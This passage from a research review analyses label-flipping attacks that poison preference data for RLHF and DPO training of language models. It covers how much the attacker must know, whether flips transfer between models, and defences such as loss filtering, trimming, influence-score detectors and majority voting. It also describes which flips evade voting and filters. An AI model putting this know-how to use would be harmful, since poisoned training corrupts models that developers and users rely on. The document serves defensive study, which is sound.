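The saving rises with each increase in the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. A model with more features should therefore be harder to attack with few flips, and within each dataset the largest model gave the smallest saving. On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, PCM saved no flips. After the researchers set aside a fifth of that dataset for testing, about 3,060 comparisons remained for training, slightly fewer than the smallest model's 3,072 features.

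But the savings are modest given how far the real datasets exceed the fivefold threshold. Rounding may partly explain this. A linear programme of this kind always has a best solution with no more partial flips than features. In PKU-SafeRLHF, RankPoison flips about 3,700 labels and the models have between 3,072 and 5,120 features, so the solution could have about as many partial flips to round as the original attack had flips.

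The changes in length are a bigger problem for the method. If the exchange worked as intended, the last two columns would match. On HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini lost half of the added length. The losses for the two Llama models are less certain, because their results with RankPoison varied widely between runs. With Llama 2 13B on PKU-SafeRLHF, PCM made the answers longer than the original attack had. Longer answers are what this attacker wants, but the difference still suggests that the two sets of flips weren't equivalent.

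A simpler way to save flips is to make fewer of them. If RankPoison's effect were proportional to the number of flips, leaving out 30.4% of them at random would have made Phi-3.5-mini's answers on HH-RLHF 38% longer. PCM saved the same number of flips but made the answers only 27% longer. By the same rough calculation, PCM did about as well as random omission for Llama 2 13B on that dataset, and better in the other four cases. Kusaka and colleagues didn't run RankPoison at the reduced poison rates, so the table doesn't establish that solving the linear programme was worthwhile.

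### When the features change during training

The exchange is exact only if the features stay fixed, and in these experiments they didn't. PCM matched the sum of features taken from a single layer before training, but DPO then trained every layer of the language model. In full DPO, each flip shifts the gradient of every parameter, so matching the shifts exactly would take billions of equations for at most 160,800 labels, and only the original flips would solve them. PCM can use fewer flips only by matching a much shorter summary of each response, and the models' answers depend on more than that summary.

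Yang and colleagues face a similar difficulty with neural networks. Their equation still holds at $\theta^\dagger$ if the attacker calculates every shift there, but this requires the target model's parameters, so the attacker must first build the model they want the victim to end up with. Even then, a perfect solution only ensures that the gradient is zero at $\theta^\dagger$. Training starts from the reference model and may settle at another point with zero gradient, and a small residual no longer guarantees that the trained model will be close to the target.

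Flexible features could also help the attacker. Kusaka and colleagues consider a network that can learn any representation, including one in which responses differ only in their score under the attacker's target reward. The new flips would then have to satisfy one equation instead of thousands, and the minimum number of flips could be far lower than with fixed features. They think this case is too pessimistic for a developer to rely on, because many representations would fit the flipped labels equally well and the attacker can't control which one the victim's model learns.

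## How much must the attacker know about the model and the data?

An attacker searching for the smallest set of flips needs every comparison in the dataset, the parameters of the target policy and the exact features that the victim will train on. Yang and colleagues list the need for exact features as a limitation of their work. Few attackers would know all of this. An annotator, for example, may see a few thousand comparisons and not know which model the developer will train.

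The table lists six levels of attacker knowledge, each adding to the one above it. Each method appears at the level with the least knowledge needed to use it.

| What the attacker knows | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| The comparisons one annotator labels | Choosing flips by reading: a longer response, a topic, a resemblance to the target |
| The whole dataset | Sorting all comparisons by length or another countable trait |
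| A public embedding or judge model | Topic classifiers, distance between text embeddings, RankPoison with a public harm classifier |
| A surrogate model trained on clean comparisons | RankPoison's original filter, distance in a learned embedding or in reward, margin ranking, safety features |
| The victim's architecture | Gradients and influence scores calculated for the victim's own kind of model |
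| The victim's exact representation | The smallest set of flips for a target policy, or a cheaper version of an existing attack |

Real attackers don't always gain these levels of knowledge in order. If a developer fine-tunes a public model, anyone can download its starting features, even an annotator who has seen only 1% of the data. Wu and colleagues therefore treat knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data separately. Their attacker may or may not know the model's architecture, and may see all or only part of the data.

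### Replacing the victim's model

For the simulated robots, Wu and colleagues used a stand-in network to choose which comparisons to flip, then tested those flips on the victim's network. Promotion attacks were "essentially as effective" as those built on the true architecture, and demotion attacks were nearly as effective. This tests directly whether flips transfer, but it is an easy test because both networks had three layers and differed only in the width of the middle layer, which had 16 units in the stand-in and 32 in the victim's network.

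Distance ranking needs no model when it uses raw features. Wu and colleagues consider this a practical concern because the people who give preferences could apply such a simple rule themselves.

RankPoison needs a clean reward model only for its filter, which removes the comparisons that would damage safety most if flipped. Wang and colleagues replaced that model with BeaverDam-7B, a public classifier of harmful answers, and repeated the whole attack.

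| Model used for the filter | Answers longer than the clean model's (%) | Average length (tokens) | Harmful answers (%) | Average score from the clean reward model | Poisoned reward model scores the safer response higher (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean reward model | 73.10 | 85.63 | 9.90 | 2.69 | 68.95 |
| BeaverDam-7B | 75.72 | 90.76 | 8.31 | 2.76 | 65.40 |
| No filter | 82.41 | 116.12 | 16.67 | 2.10 | 65.76 |

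The substitute worked at least as well on the language model's answers. The harm figures are biased in its favour, because BeaverDam-7B both filtered the flips and graded the results. But the clean reward model, which had no part in that filter, also gave these answers the highest average score. The last column is less favourable, since the poisoned reward model judged safety no better with the substitute than with no filter.

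BeaverDam-7B was also unusually well suited to the task because it comes from the BeaverTails project, whose data closely resemble the dataset under attack. A moderation model built for other kinds of text might filter less well. The attacker still needed access to the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave relaxing it to later work.

### Do different models rank the same comparisons highest?

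Margin ranking depends more on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues ranked the same comparisons with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, each trained on clean data, and compared the top of each list. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, while Llama 2 shared almost nothing with either. They conclude that the most influential comparisons are specific to the model, though they suggest that the partial overlap might let an attacker use an open model to choose flips for attacking a closed one. They didn't test this by training one model on flips chosen with another.

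The 22% overlap between Mistral and Gemma is far above chance. Each model's top 0.5% contains about 212 comparisons, and the two shared about 47, whereas two unrelated rankings would share about one.

Overlap at the very top also understates how well two rankings agree. If two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution, a 22% overlap in the top 0.5% implies a correlation of about 0.7. The comparisons that one model ranks highest would then score, on average, 70% as far above the mean under the other model. An overlap of 2% implies a correlation of about 0.2, which would reduce that figure to 20%. By this rough calculation, flips chosen with Mistral should work fairly well against Gemma but lose most of their advantage against Llama 2.

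Even that may be too pessimistic, because different flips can have the same effect. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, 90 agreeing comparisons tested warnings. Two attackers who each flipped ten of those at random would have about one in common, yet both would lower the weight on warnings by the same amount. Similarly, a harmlessness dataset may contain thousands of comparisons between a refusal and a dangerous answer. Two models could rank different ones highest, but flipping either group would have much the same effect.

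A surrogate can also help even if it ranks the comparisons in the wrong order. If the surrogate and the victim score the same response as safer, the attacker can avoid flips that work against the goal. The only way to measure how much of the advantage over random flipping remains is to train the victim on the flips chosen with the surrogate.

### Tests on other language models

No published experiment appears to have chosen flips with one language model and tested them on another. The nearest test concerns ordinary fine-tuning on examples that the attacker adds. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that made a model refuse requests, output a command or comply with harmful requests. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, the attack's success rate on LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used.

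The selection method SAILS needs no access to the model's weights or gradients. It trains the victim model on a few hundred sets of poisoned examples, records how well each attack works, and trains a small text model to predict the result for new sets. It then tests the most promising sets with further training runs. SAILS raised attack success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best influence-score methods. It also worked on Kimi-K2.5 when the researchers could fine-tune that model only through an API. An attacker who can repeatedly run the victim's training can therefore make up for not knowing the model's internals, though few annotators could run that training.

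To test transfer, Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B and ten random sets, and used them unchanged on nine other models. The best chosen set outperformed the best random set on six of the nine models for refusals, four for commands and six for harmful compliance.

Sixteen wins out of 27 is weak evidence of transfer, since chance alone would produce at least 16 wins 22% of the time. Results varied widely by model. The chosen sets won all three comparisons on LLaMA-3.1-8B, a close relative of the original model. On Mistral-7B, a random set planted the command almost perfectly and easily beat every chosen set. The averages are somewhat more favourable to the attacker, because many chosen sets beat the random average for refusals and harmful compliance. But an attacker can't know in advance which of ten sets will work best on an unfamiliar model.

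A second test used TRAK, an approximate influence score. Ten models each selected a set of examples, and the researchers tried every set on every model. In 30 cases, the set that worked best against a model was never the one selected with its own scores. Muhamed and colleagues take this as evidence that influence scores are model-specific and don't transfer, but it seems to be better evidence that using the victim's own gradients helped little. If it made no difference which model supplied the scores, each model's own set would come first about one time in ten, or about three times in 30. Zero is not far below that, and it doesn't suggest that an attacker does worse by using another model's scores.

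*DPOison-VL* tested whether image alterations made using one model work against others, but not whether a selection of comparisons does. Images altered with the help of Qwen3-VL-2B strengthened the attack on three other models, by as much as 58.5 percentage points on InternVL3.5-1B. The control used the same selected comparisons with unaltered images, so the gain came entirely from the alterations.

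The most encouraging result for an attacker is the transfer between models that Hu, Koyejo and Potts found, although they selected comparisons without flipping any.

### Seeing only part of the data

Wu and colleagues also limited how much of the dataset the attacker could see and alter. In promotion attacks on the simulated robots and Atari games, success fell "relatively slowly" as the visible share shrank. They didn't repeat this test on the language model.

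A short calculation suggests why the fall might be slow. Suppose each comparison is scored by how much flipping it would help the attacker, and the scores follow a bell curve. The attacker wants to flip 1% of the whole dataset but can choose only from a random subset. The last column gives the average score of the chosen flips, in standard deviations above the mean score of all comparisons.

| Share of the dataset the attacker sees | Share of the visible comparisons they must flip | Average score of the flips |
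|---|---:|---:|
| All | 1% | 2.67 |
| Half | 2% | 2.42 |
| A tenth | 10% | 1.75 |
| Four annotators' work out of 70 | 17.5% | 1.47 |
| One annotator's work out of 70 | 70% | 0.50 |

An attacker who sees half the data loses only 9% of targeted selection's advantage over random flipping, because the best comparisons to flip in one half are nearly as good as the best overall. Four annotators working together would keep more than half of the advantage. One annotator would lose most of it, because they would have to flip 70% of their labels to reach the same poison rate. If that annotator aimed to poison only 0.1% of the dataset, they would flip 7% of their labels and keep 57% of the advantage.

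The calculation assumes that useful comparisons are common, but they may be very rare when the attacker wants to promote a single response. If 90 comparisons in the dataset reject near-copies of that response, one annotator out of 70 would expect to label only one or two of them, and the other 88 or so would keep their honest labels. Partial knowledge therefore handicaps an attacker much more in promoting one response than in changing a widespread trait such as length.

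To aim for a full target policy, the attacker also needs the required sum of shifts, $-g^\dagger$, which depends on every comparison in the dataset. An attacker who sees a random tenth of the comparisons can estimate this sum by multiplying the total for that tenth by ten, but any error in the estimate makes the search aim for the wrong sum. Yang and colleagues test their solvers only with the full sum.

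### What a lone annotator lacks

Most of these methods assume that the honest labels already exist. Pathmanathan and colleagues, for example, train a model on the complete clean dataset before ranking comparisons by margin. A malicious annotator has to submit labels while the developer is still collecting that dataset, so they can only use a surrogate model trained on other data. No published margin-ranking attack on language models tests such a surrogate. An intruder who alters the finished dataset already has the honest labels and can train on them.

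In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, the attacker operates the training platform, so they hold the user's whole dataset and run the training. This puts them at the bottom of the table, among the attackers who know the most. But their attack needs only a topic classifier, so it doesn't show how much damage an attacker with this much knowledge could do.

Annotators usually can't choose their comparisons either, though in Anthropic's data they wrote the prompts. They label comparisons one at a time and may be unable to go back, but they can still target their flips by flipping every comparison that looks useful enough, without ranking them all first. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies attackers who adapt as the data arrive and calculates limits on the damage they can do. Its experiment on language-model data trains a small linear reward model on numerical ratings,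 so the resulting limits don't directly apply to flipped comparisons.

Finally, an annotator may not know how the developer merges several people's labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses RLHF that ignores who gave each label. In that case, the labels affect the outcome only through the share of annotators who prefer each response to each prompt. If three people label every comparison and the developer keeps all three labels, one dishonest annotator can move that share by a third on each comparison.

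When three annotators label each comparison by majority vote, a single annotator can change the final label only if the other two disagree. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on 62% of helpfulness preferences, so the other two would disagree on about 38% of comparisons. With five annotators and independent errors, the other four would split evenly on about 22% of comparisons.

The vote also changes which flips are worth making. People disagree most often about comparisons in which the two responses are about equally good, and these tend to have margins near zero. An annotator who flipped the comparisons with the largest margins would usually be outvoted, because those are the ones on which everyone else is most likely to agree. RankPoison's filter keeps comparisons with small margins, so its flips should survive more often. No published experiment seems to have tested either method against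 a majority vote.

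## Are the most damaging flips also the easiest to catch?

A majority vote stops flips of clear-cut comparisons more often than flips of close calls. Defences that search the finished dataset for bad labels should also catch the first kind more often. When one response is much better than the other, a flip contradicts the rest of the data, so the flipped label should have a high loss under a model trained on that data. A flipped close call looks like ordinary disagreement. This suggests that an attacker has to choose between doing damage and avoiding detection, although successful flips weaken this tradeoff by changing the model that the developer uses to look for them.

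### Why a loss filter can miss the flips

The simplest defence is to train a model on the suspect dataset, remove the comparisons with the highest loss and train again. This would work well against margin ranking if the developer had a model trained on the original labels, because margin ranking picks the flips with the highest loss under that model. But the developer has only the poisoned dataset, and a model trained on it has learned from the flips too.

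In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, an attacker who flips 50 agreeing comparisons about warnings lowers the weight on warnings to −0.41. These are the losses under the resulting model:

| Comparisons | Number | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear writing, label favours it | 810 | 0.11 |
| Clear writing, original label opposes it | 90 | 2.30 |
| Warnings, label favours them | 40 | 0.92 |
| Warnings, flipped label opposes them | 50 | 0.51 |
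| Warnings, original label opposes them | 10 | 0.51 |

The flipped labels have a lower loss than the honest labels they contradict. A filter that removed the 50 comparisons with the highest loss would take all 50 from the second row and leave every flip in place. A filter that removed 130 would also delete the 40 remaining labels in favour of warnings, completing the attack.

A smaller attack is easier to detect, but flips on a rarer subject still do more damage and stand out less, because fewer honest labels oppose them. Ten flips about warnings, the rarer subject, lower the weight on warnings from 2.20 to 1.39, and each flipped label has a loss of 1.61. Ten flips about clear writing lower the weight on clear writing only to 2.08, and each flipped label has a loss of 2.20.

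### Loss filtering against RankPoison

Wang and colleagues tried this defence on RankPoison. They removed the 5% of training examples with the highest loss, then retrained.

| Measurement | No flips | RankPoison | RankPoison after filtering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers longer than the clean model's (%) | – | 73.10 | 65.31 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.10 | 85.63 | 76.83 |
| Harmful answers (%) | 7.41 | 9.90 | 11.96 |
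| Average score from the clean reward model | 2.54 | 2.69 | 2.36 |
| Retrained reward model scores the safer response higher (%) | 69.92 | 68.95 | 69.93 |

Filtering removed about two fifths of the added length but made the language model more harmful. The weak effect on length is expected, because the attack deliberately flips comparisons with small margins. Even the clean reward model disagreed with about 30% of test labels, so the training data probably contained many original labels with a higher loss than RankPoison's flips. Some of those would have been correct labels on difficult safety questions, and losing them could explain the extra harm. Wang and colleagues didn't apply the filter to clean data, which would have tested this explanation.

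Filtering restored the reward model's accuracy to its original level, but the language model's answers became more harmful, so the reward model's accuracy was again a poor indicator of safety.

Wang and colleagues tested the defence on only one way of choosing flips, so their experiment doesn't measure the trade-off between damage and detection. They didn't test it on RankPoison without its quality filter, which made answers much longer and flipped comparisons with larger margins. A loss filter might have caught more of those flips. They also didn't test it on random flips from the eligible pool, some of which would have had large margins too.

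### Outlier removal and noisy labels

Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of defences against their promotion and demotion attacks. Their loss filter removes 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker flipped, so it assumes that the developer knows how many were flipped. A spectral filter joins the numerical representations of the two responses, with the preferred one first, and removes comparisons that stand out from the main pattern in the data. Meta-Sift, a method from 2023, searches for a subset of the data that is likely to be clean.

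The remaining defence, ALIBI, keeps all the data but adds random noise to the labels so that training can't depend heavily on any one of them. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the original labels from the noisy ones.

None of the defences that Wu and colleagues ran on LLaMA-7B had a significant effect. The attacker had flipped 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, and promotion and demotion still succeeded nearly every time. The researchers left out Meta-Sift because it would have required training and evaluating the language model repeatedly.

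The dataset's many near-copies are a plausible explanation. Flips that reinforce one another are easy for the model to fit, so their loss is low. They also supply consistent evidence that survives the noise ALIBI adds. Wu and colleagues didn't report how many flips each filter removed, so this explanation is untested.

ALIBI did better on the Amazon reviews, where it cut the attack's success rate with 10% of the labels flipped from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion. This was a demanding test, because flipping 5% was already enough for complete success without a defence. ALIBI also helped considerably with two of the three simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2D, but not with Reacher. On the Atari games it was the most effective defence, though the loss filter was usually almost as effective.

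The spectral filter did little in any of these settings. This is unsurprising, since a label flip leaves both responses genuine and changes only which one is marked as preferred. Attacks on the robots and games remained fairly successful against every defence once the attacker had flipped 10% of the labels.

### Trimming without looking for the flips

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two defences for DPO that avoid the problem of finding the flips. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ comparisons whose reversal could move training furthest, whether or not anyone has reversed them. $K$ is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. The score for each comparison is

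$$s_i = \beta\|d_i\|,$$

the length of the gradient shift that a flip would cause. A long feature difference can go with a margin near zero, so Trim-K can remove comparisons that a loss filter would probably ignore.

Soft-Trim-K keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. In the main experiment, with $K$ set to 48,000, the weights rose from 0.09 for the highest-scoring comparison to almost 1 for the 48,000th. The total reduction in weight was equivalent to removing about 29,800 comparisons.

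The guarantee covers any set of up to $K$ flips, whatever the attacker's goal, whereas each impossibility certificate described earlier covers only one target. It bounds how far the training gradient can differ from that of ordinary DPO on the full, clean dataset. The bound is the sum of the error from discarding honest data and the effect of the remaining flips, none of which can score higher than the highest score left in the dataset. If training also stays within a limited distance of the reference model, and the remaining data cover every direction in which the policy moves, the bound also limits how far the trained policy can drift.

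A small example shows how trimming can raise the worst-case error. Suppose two of ten comparisons have a score of 2, the other eight have a score of 0.5, and the attacker can flip two. Under ordinary DPO, the flips can shift the average gradient by up to $(2+2)/10 = 0.4$. After trimming the top two, surviving flips can shift it by only $(0.5+0.5)/8 = 0.125$. But by the paper's formula, discarding two honest comparisons can add an error of up to 0.5, for a total of 0.625. The limit for trimming, calculated from the scores alone, is never lower than the corresponding limit for ordinary DPO. Trimming can still help in practice, because the actual error from discarding data may be much smaller than the formula's upper limit. Yang and colleagues state that their bounds don't rank the defences.

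### Which flips does trimming stop?

The main tests of the defences used the Stanford Human Preferences experiment described earlier, in which each attack flipped 48,000 labels, or 30% of the dataset. "Top-impact" flips have the highest scores. The table again gives the KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. The "penalty" is an extra term that penalizes moving away from the reference parameters.

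| Training method | No flips | Random | Top-impact | BMP-A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
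| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Trim-K nearly eliminated the damage from top-impact flips because it used the same ranking as the attack and so removed every flipped comparison. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. Yang and colleagues measured the same figure when they trimmed a clean dataset by that amount, and 0.007 with Soft-Trim-K. The zeros in the first column make the defences look better than they would in practice, because the researchers turned trimming off when there was no attack, which a developer wouldn't know to do.

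Against BMP-A, both trimming methods did worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped comparisons were among the 48,000 with the highest scores, so Trim-K discarded more honest labels than flipped ones. Flips still made up 25% of the remaining data.

The flips that could do the most damage individually were easy to guard against, but a coordinated set did nearly twice as much damage to standard DPO, and trimming left most of that set in place.

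Adding the penalty made trimming useful against BMP-A, but most of the improvement came from the penalty itself. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and Trim-K reduced it further to 0.118. To check whether the scores mattered, Yang and colleagues also removed the same number of comparisons at random. Trimming by score did better than random removal by 0.009 under BMP-A, but worse by 0.004 under random flips and by 0.009 on clean labels.

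The penalty limits what the model learns from honest labels as well as flipped ones, which is why it worsens the result by 0.069 even without an attack. WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for training data that differ from the data a model receives in use, show this effect more strongly. Their results hardly change between columns, and the policies they train are almost as far from the clean policy without an attack as with one.

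DR-DPO, as Yang and colleagues implemented it, also works like a gradual loss filter because it gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss. It increased the damage from every kind of flip and more than tripled the damage under BMP-A. Yang and colleagues suggest the same mechanism as in the warnings example: once the model fits the flipped labels, the honest labels that oppose them become the ones with a high loss.

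### Does the defence help at lower poison rates?

Most attacks on language models poison far less than 30% of the data, so Yang and colleagues tested smaller BMP-A attacks on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. Each cell gives the divergence for standard DPO, Trim-K and Trim-K with the penalty, in that order. These divergences are calculated over two responses per prompt instead of 100, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

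| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 / 0.018 / 0.030 | 0.035 / 0.042 / 0.034 | 0.076 / 0.087 / 0.038 | 0.110 / 0.126 / 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 / 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.034 / 0.038 / 0.048 | 0.083 / 0.104 / 0.066 | 0.120 / 0.150 / 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 / 0.013 / 0.024 | 0.024 / 0.030 / 0.027 | 0.049 / 0.061 / 0.029 | 0.071 / 0.077 / 0.030 |

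With 5% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty ended up at least twice as far from the clean policy as standard DPO with no defence. It clearly helped only when 20% or more were flipped. This is partly because BMP-A ended up further from its target when it flipped fewer labels, so there was less damage to prevent. On the evidence so far, a developer who expects an attack on the scale of RankPoison, with 5% of the labels flipped, would have little reason to use this defence.

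Trim-K without the penalty did no better than standard DPO at any flip rate. In a separate test with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues tried seven values of $K$ and used the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have, to pick the best one. The best value was zero in eight of nine runs.

A test with a very small neural policy gave similar results at 30%. The divergence was 0.213 for standard DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.115 for Trim-K and the penalty together. The scores change during training in such a model, and recalculating them every 500 steps lowered the divergence of the combined method to 0.106. Nobody has yet tested the method on a full language model.

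### Influence scores as detectors

Min and colleagues instead tried to find the bad labels directly. Their detector uses the same influence formula an attacker might, but measures how much each comparison raises the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons. Comparisons that raise it a lot are suspect.

They tested the detector on two datasets of 15,000 labels each. In the length-biased dataset described earlier, they had flipped 6.56% of the labels. In the other, they had flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They summarised the results by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random flipped comparison above a random unflipped one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

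| Detector | AUC, length flips | AUC, sycophancy flips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence scores | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Other scoring methods | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

One of the other methods ranks comparisons by how little probability the reward model gives to the labelled preference. This produces the same order as ranking by loss, so the result directly measures how poorly loss identifies these flips. Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which response was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence scores detected 5.3% more of the length flips than GPT-4o and 25.6% more than Gemini. For sycophancy flips, they detected 14.8% more than GPT-4o and 11.9% more than Gemini.

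A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still raises many false alarms when flips are rare. The length dataset contained about 984 flips. If the scores of flipped and unflipped comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would flag about 1,640 unflipped comparisons while catching half of the flips. A detector with an AUC of 0.6 would flag about 5,050 to catch as many.

Some of those false alarms would be useful, because the original labels contain errors too. When Min and colleagues applied the detector to Anthropic's unaltered labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

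The detector depends on the trusted set matching the attack. To find length flips, Min and colleagues used trusted comparisons in which the better response was shorter. Fifty were enough, but taking them from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, reduced the AUC to 0.62. A developer who suspected a bias towards long answers could easily build such a set, but one who didn't know the attacker's goal would have to guess what to include. A set about length might not help find flips that promote a false medical claim.

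The flips in these detection tests weren't chosen to maximise damage or avoid detection. In the length test, the researchers took a random fifth of the dataset and flipped every label in it that favoured the shorter response, which amounts to flipping a random sample of such labels. In the sycophancy test, they flipped labels only where the two responses differed by less than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

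In principle, influence scores should work best against the most damaging flips if the developer's trusted set measures the same behaviour the attacker wants to change. But the ordinary score is small for any label the model has learned well, including a flipped one. A developer could apply the same correction as an attacker, but it is not yet known whether the corrected scores would find optimised flips.

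### More labels per comparison, fewer per annotator

A developer can also make flips harder before training begins by collecting several labels for each comparison and limiting how many each annotator supplies. Suppose an attacker wants to flip 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons. With one label per comparison, the attacker needs 1,000 dishonest labels. With three labels per comparison and a majority vote, the attacker needs 2,000 if honest annotators always agree, two on each targeted comparison.

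Honest annotators often disagree, so the attack can work without such coordination. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on helpfulness 62% of the time. At that rate, a lone dishonest label decides 38% of the votes, so the attacker needs about 2,600 dishonest labels to flip 1,000 comparisons. If each annotator can give at most 500 labels, the attack requires at least six people who reverse every label they give, compared with two when each comparison has only one label.

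The next table shows how many comparisons four dishonest annotators could flip if the developer assigned the work at random and in equal shares.

| Arrangement | Honest annotators always agree | Honest annotators agree 62% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| One label each, 70 annotators | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Three labels each, 70 annotators | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Three labels each, 210 annotators | 0.08% | 2.2% |

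When honest annotators often disagree, collecting three labels from the same 70 people does not reduce the number of flips, because each dishonest annotator labels three times as many comparisons. Tripling the team keeps each person's workload the same and cuts the number of comparisons the attackers can flip by more than half. In both three-label arrangements, about nine in ten of the flips that get through are on comparisons where the other two annotators disagreed. Those comparisons tend to be close calls, and a loss filter would also struggle to catch flips on them.

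Repeated labels also let a developer compare annotators. Someone who reversed every label would agree with an honest colleague 38% of the time instead of 62%, and a few dozen shared comparisons would usually reveal this. Someone who reversed one label in six at random would agree 58% of the time. Over 500 shared comparisons, chance typically moves an honest annotator's rate by about two percentage points, so a four-point gap would be suspicious but not conclusive. If that person reversed the same number of labels but chose only close calls, on which honest annotators agree little more than half the time, the gap would almost disappear.
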